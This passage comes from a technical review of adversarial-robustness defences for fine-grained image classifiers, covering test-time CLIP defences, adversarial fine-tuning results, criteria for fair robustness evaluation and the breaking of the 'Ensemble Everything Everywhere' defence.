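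The ResNet-50 results are harder to interpret. In their main tests, Jang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 at 1/255 and the vision transformers at 4/255, so the smaller budget may explain why R-TPT and T-VSS kept much of their accuracy on ResNet-50. The attack may also have been too weak, because it estimated the gradient at each step from a single random set of 64 views. Averaging over several sets might have lowered accuracy further.

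Nobody appears to have attacked A-TPT in this way. It shares its main components with R-TPT (random views, selection by confidence, one step of prompt tuning and a weighted average), and an attack through those components reduced R-TPT's robust accuracy to zero. A-TPT would probably lose most of its robust accuracy too. The attack would need some changes, because A-TPT marks the top 20% of locations, which is a discrete choice like the selection of locations in HERBS. The attacker could approximate this choice smoothly, or leave the attention alone and alter only the marked regions. The smoothness weights are differentiable, so the attacker could also flatten the maps of the views that support the wrong label.

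Such a test is slow. With 64 views, one pass through A-TPT takes 2.71 seconds, so 100 steps would take at least four and a half minutes per image, or about 185 hours for the 2,463 test images of Flowers. To save time, an evaluator could use 16 views, which hardly changes A-TPT's accuracy, or a random sample of the images. A wait of a few minutes would not deter a real attacker who wants to change the label of a single photograph.

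### When the attack reveals the label

Another weakness of the usual test is that the attack can reveal the correct class. On FGVC-Aircraft, ATAC correctly classified 19.7% of clean images and 50.0% of attacked ones, which is possible only if the attack adds information about the answer. Su and Balogh explain that untargeted PGD pushes an image's feature vector directly away from its correct class, so the direction of the push reveals the class. Altering the image undoes part of the push, and a defence can use the resulting change in the feature vector to infer where the vector started.

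ATAC's accuracy varied with the attack. Raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 127.5/255 should make classification nearly impossible, but it increased ATAC's accuracy on aircraft to 68.1%. A targeted attack reduced it to 8.3%. Averaged over six datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 81.4% under the standard attack, 88.7% at the larger budget and 35.4% under the targeted attack. The targeted attack used no knowledge of ATAC, and undefended CLIP had only 0.2% accuracy under it.

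Other defences may benefit from the same effect. With ViT-B/16, T-VSS correctly classified 24.4% of attacked aircraft images and 24.3% of clean ones. With ResNet-50, the figures were 20.3% and 18.0%. A-TPT shows no such direct sign, since its robust accuracy is below its clean accuracy on every dataset, but it also compares views that have each lost part of the perturbation. Hai and colleagues report no test with targeted PGD. Such a test would need much less compute than a fully adaptive attack, since the attacker would compute the perturbation on undefended CLIP, and it would show how much of the 45.7% depends on information from the attack itself.

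## Comparing the defences on equal terms

The table below gives the lowest robust accuracy found so far for each defence, which is the tightest upper limit on its true robustness. None of these networks had adversarial training.

| Defence | Type | Dataset | Backbone | Budget | Attack | Clean | Robust | AutoAttack or adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | Class separation | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 89.2% | 0.3% | AutoAttack |
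| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | Class separation | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.5% | 0.0% | Both |
| Input-gradient penalty | Lower sensitivity | ImageNet | Swin-B | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 77.8% | 51.6% | AutoAttack |
| Attention-weighted prototypes, attention branch | Class separation, attention | CUB | VGG-16 | 8/255 | Transfer | 80.4% | 12.9% | Neither |
| Attention-weighted prototypes, prototype branch | Class separation, attention | CUB | VGG-16 | 8/255 | Transfer | 73.2% | 15.4% | Neither |
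| HERBS | Background suppression | CUB | Swin | None | None | 93.1% | Not measured | Neither |
| Boosting and suppressing strips | Salient-region suppression | CUB | ResNet-50 | None | None | 89.3% | Not measured | Neither |
| Shuffled training images | Altered training data | CUB | ResNet-50 | None | None | 87.8% | Not measured | Neither |
| ROCK | Parts | Pascal-Part-C | Segmenter | 2/255 | AutoAttack with adaptive gradients | 80.7% | 5.7% | Both |
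| Differentiable part map | Parts | Part-ImageNet | Segmenter | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 95.4% | 0.0% | AutoAttack |
| TTC | Test-time, CLIP | Stanford Cars | ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | Adaptive PGD | 48.1% | 0.0% | Adaptive |
| R-TPT | Test-time, CLIP | Flowers | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | Adaptive PGD | 68.7% | 0.0% | Adaptive |
| A-TPT | Test-time, CLIP | Flowers | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | PGD on undefended CLIP | 70.1% | 52.6% | Neither |

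The clean accuracies for TTC and R-TPT come from Hai and colleagues, while Su and Balogh and Jang and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks. The transfer attack of Nakka and Salzmann may have used a budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, but the limits in the table hold either way. Three other test-time defences (TTP, T-VSS and ATAC) had accuracies between 0.9% and 7.2% on vision transformers under adaptive attacks at 4/255.

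### Why a ranking would mislead

Sorting the table by robust accuracy would mix tests of very different difficulty. ROCK kept 23.3% accuracy on Pascal-Part-C at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 5.7% at 2/255, so it ranks above or below the attention-weighted prototypes depending on the budget chosen.

The number of classes also affects how to interpret robust accuracy. A classifier that always gives the same label is immune to every attack, and it is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% of the time on CUB. A robust accuracy of 10% is therefore no better than this baseline on CIFAR-10, but about 20 times better on CUB.

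Nakka and Salzmann also cropped every image to a box that annotators had drawn around the bird or car, which removes much of the background that an attacker could exploit. Outside a benchmark, another network would have to find the bird or car first, and the attacker could target that network too. The evaluations of the CLIP defences mention no such boxes.

Changing the backbone can reverse the ranking of two defences. On the eight datasets that Hai and colleagues used, plain averaging of altered views beat MTA by about 32% to 27% with ViT-B/16, but MTA was slightly ahead with ViT-B/32, at 35.0% against 34.3%.

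Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. Hai and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps against vision transformers at 4/255, while Su and Balogh ran it for 10 steps at the same budget. Against ResNet-50, Hai and colleagues used a single step at 1/255, which makes PGD almost the same as FGSM. A-TPT's 48.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet comes from this far weaker test.

### What adversarial training reaches on fine-grained data

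Most recent work fine-tunes a pretrained network on attacked images of the new classes instead of training a robust fine-grained classifier from scratch. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, did this with a Swin-B network that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They trained a separate network for each perturbation budget, using 7-step PGD, and tested it at the same budget.

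| Dataset | Parameters trained | Clean (4/255) | 10-step PGD (4/255) | AutoAttack (4/255) | Clean (8/255) | 10-step PGD (8/255) | AutoAttack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | All | 69.1% | 39.3% | 32.4% | 65.3% | 24.5% | 20.2% |
| Dogs | Final layer | 91.5% | 69.0% | 52.8% | 88.0% | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Dogs | Final layer and bias terms | 89.3% | 66.9% | 56.9% | 86.2% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
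| Flowers | All | 85.4% | 68.4% | 64.6% | 80.1% | 48.4% | 43.1% |
| Flowers | Final layer | 81.3% | 62.4% | 49.3% | 80.7% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Flowers | Final layer and bias terms | 86.7% | 69.8% | 63.4% | 84.1% | 49.7% | 45.6% |

The results for dogs are probably too good, because the network may have seen some of the test images during pretraining on ImageNet. This would help explain why training only the final layer works so well on dogs and why retraining everything does so much damage. Zhao and Bagchi also report results from the training epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, so all their figures are slightly optimistic. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 random test images, so differences of two or three points may be chance.

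Full fine-tuning works better when it starts from a final layer that has already had adversarial training. On dogs at 4/255, this raised clean accuracy from 69.1% to 89.4% and accuracy under 10-step PGD from 39.3% to 64.6%.

Adversarial fine-tuning and A-TPT can be compared fairly directly on Flowers at 4/255. The adversarially fine-tuned Swin-B had 85.4% clean accuracy and 64.6% under AutoAttack. A-TPT had 70.1% clean accuracy and 52.6% under an attack that was not adapted to the defence. Adversarial training therefore did better on both measures and under a stricter test, but unlike A-TPT, it needed labelled flower photographs.

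*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning, with training attacks at 4/255, on six datasets: aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, Caltech-101 and satellite images. For each combination, the study adds up the accuracies on these datasets under five conditions: clean images, common corruptions such as blur or snow, and AutoAttack under three kinds of limit, one of which is 4/255 per pixel value.

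The best combination was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, fully fine-tuned for 50 epochs with TRADES. It scored 19.79 out of 30, an average accuracy of 66%. The best average was about 26% after only five epochs and about 30% when only the final layer was trained. The best networks stayed above 80% under all five conditions on Caltech-101 and the satellite images, but not on the four fine-grained datasets. The paper reports these aggregate scores, and the clean and robust accuracies on individual datasets are in the project's code repository.

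Its AutoAttack figures are probably a little high, because the test cycles through the attacks from one image to the next, so each image seems to face only one. Standard AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. In Croce and Hein's results, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has an average accuracy of 46.7% under the four separate attacks and 44.0% when they are combined, while the Max-Mahalanobis model drops from 31.3% to 0.0%. The shortcut is acceptable for comparing adversarially trained networks but would be useless for most of the defences in the first table.

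Neither study includes CUB, the bird dataset, and the adversarially trained baselines for birds are older. At 8/255, Hoffmann and colleagues' ProtoPNet kept 24.2% accuracy on birds, while Nakka and Salzmann's attentional pooling network with VGG-16 kept 16.9% on birds and 50.8% on cars. The VGG-19 version did not converge on birds and scored 0% even on clean images. These robust accuracies were measured with 10-step PGD, which gave accuracies up to 16 points higher than AutoAttack on dogs, so they may also be too high.

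### Requirements for a fair test

A fair evaluation of a defence needs at least the following steps:

1. Attack the whole system, including every operation between the image and the label. This means averaging the gradient over any random draws and replacing any discrete choice with a smooth approximation.
2. Increase the number of steps and the budget. Accuracy should fall with more steps until it levels off, and it should reach zero when the budget is large enough to replace the image entirely.
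3. Run attacks that do not use the target's gradients, both gradient-free attacks and transfer attacks from several substitute models. If one of them beats the white-box attack, as it did with the attention-weighted prototypes, the white-box attack is too weak.
4. Confirm that the attack can succeed at all, by running it on a modified network that is known to have an adversarial example for every image.
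5. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops making progress after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small. The version in AutoAttack starts with steps of twice the budget. It halves the step size when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far.

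For the fourth requirement, Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search as a control, with about as many tries as the attack makes. If the random search finds the planted adversarial examples too, the test is too easy to show anything about the attack.

A defence that includes a detector to reject suspected attacks needs two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find a misclassified image that the detector accepts. In the second, it must find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first version if the detector rarely rejects anything, but it should fail the second.

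Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof. A failed test does not show that a defence is weak, just as an error in a proof does not show that the theorem is false, but it leaves no good reason to believe that the defence is robust. Passing the test does not prove robustness either, since the attack may still miss adversarial examples in the real network.

### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

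In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which seemed to make a network robust without adversarial training. It has three parts. The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise. Separate classifiers then make predictions from the features at several depths of the network. Finally, a rule called CrossMax combines their scores:

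1. From each classifier's scores, it subtracts that classifier's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, it subtracts the highest score that any classifier now gives the class.
3. For each class, it outputs the third-highest of the remaining scores.

CrossMax prevents a single misled classifier from deciding the label. Suppose that three classifiers give "cat" and "dog" the scores (5, 3), (4, 2) and (1, 9). The average scores are 3.3 and 4.7, which gives "dog". The first step of CrossMax turns the scores into (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−8, 0), and the second step leaves them unchanged. With three classifiers, the natural choice for each class's final score is the second-highest, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the label is "cat".

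The defence appeared to be well supported. It kept much of its accuracy under AutoAttack, and when its developers used its gradients to turn a blank image into a cat, the result had cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often have such interpretable gradients.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' code and strengthened their attack step by step. They used a ResNet-152 without adversarial training, a budget of 8/255 and 100 test images, and averaged the results over ten runs.

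| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack based on AutoAttack's version of PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

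Removing CrossMax while computing the attack caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adversarial examples still worked when Zhang and colleagues tested them on the full defence, so CrossMax had mostly been masking the gradient. The final accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what a classifier would get by always giving the same label. On CIFAR-100, where the same strategy would give 1%, the defence retains some robustness against these attacks.

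Two existing checks would have raised suspicion. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface that became much smoother when they fixed the random noise. When they ran the test of Zimmermann and colleagues, the original evaluation found the planted adversarial example only 60% of the time. The network did have interpretable gradients, but they did not make it robust. This is a reason for caution about A-TPT, which Hai and colleagues support partly with attention maps that stay on the animal when the image is under attack.

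The attackers also made a mistake. The first version of their paper reported much lower robustness because each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. After $k$ stages, a pixel value could have moved by up to $k \times 8/255$. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and use a separate program to test them against the original defence.

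### Training time, inference time and clean accuracy

The defences also differ in when their costs arise. Adversarial training is expensive once, while test-time defences add a cost to every image.

| Method | Training time compared with ordinary training | Inference | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted prototypes, attention branch | Almost the same | Unchanged | +2.4 points on birds, −2.7 on cars |
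| Input-gradient penalty | 2.5 times | Unchanged | −6.4 points on ImageNet |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, 7-step PGD | 6.0 times | Unchanged | About 1 point worse than one-step |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, one-step FGSM | 1.7 times | Unchanged | −23.1 points on birds, −5.0 on cars |
| TTC | No training | About 6 times as long | −10.5 points on cars |
| R-TPT | No training | About 250 times as long | +1.5 points on cars |
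| A-TPT | No training | 2.71 seconds per image | +2.4 points on cars |

The times in the adversarial fine-tuning rows come from Zhao and Bagchi, who fine-tuned all parameters of Swin-B on Caltech-256. This took 2.26 hours with ordinary images, 3.85 hours with FGSM images and 13.50 hours with PGD images. The accuracy changes in the FGSM row come from Nakka and Salzmann's VGG-16 networks. The two large networks pretrained on ImageNet might lose less accuracy.

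Computing the attacks takes most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning, so training fewer parameters saves little time. Training only the final layer took 0.71 hours with ordinary images and 11.98 hours with PGD images, about 17 times as long.

One-step adversarial training from scratch can fail abruptly, but Zhao and Bagchi found no such collapse at 4/255 or 8/255 when they started from a robust pretrained network. Full fine-tuning collapsed at 16/255, but training only the final layer remained stable up to 32/255. Averaged over five datasets, Swin-B networks trained with one-step attacks were 0.39 points less accurate under 10-step PGD at 4/255 than those trained with multi-step attacks, and 1.39 points less accurate at 8/255, but took about a quarter of the time to train.

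A test-time defence takes more total time than fine-tuning once it has processed enough images. One-step fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs took 94 minutes on average. At 2.71 seconds per image, A-TPT takes that long to process about 2,100 images, or about 10,700 if it uses 16 views instead of 64. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graphics cards, and it excludes the time spent on robust pretraining. That pretraining may be unnecessary if fine-tuning is long enough. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, robustly pretrained networks did best after five epochs or when only the final layer was trained, but after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning the best of them ranked ninth.

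Whether a defence in the table gains or loses clean accuracy depends on the model it is compared with. A-TPT slightly improves CLIP's clean accuracy on cars, but it is still more than 26 points below Song and Yang's ResNet-50, which someone with labelled photographs could use instead. Part-based models also require people to label the parts.
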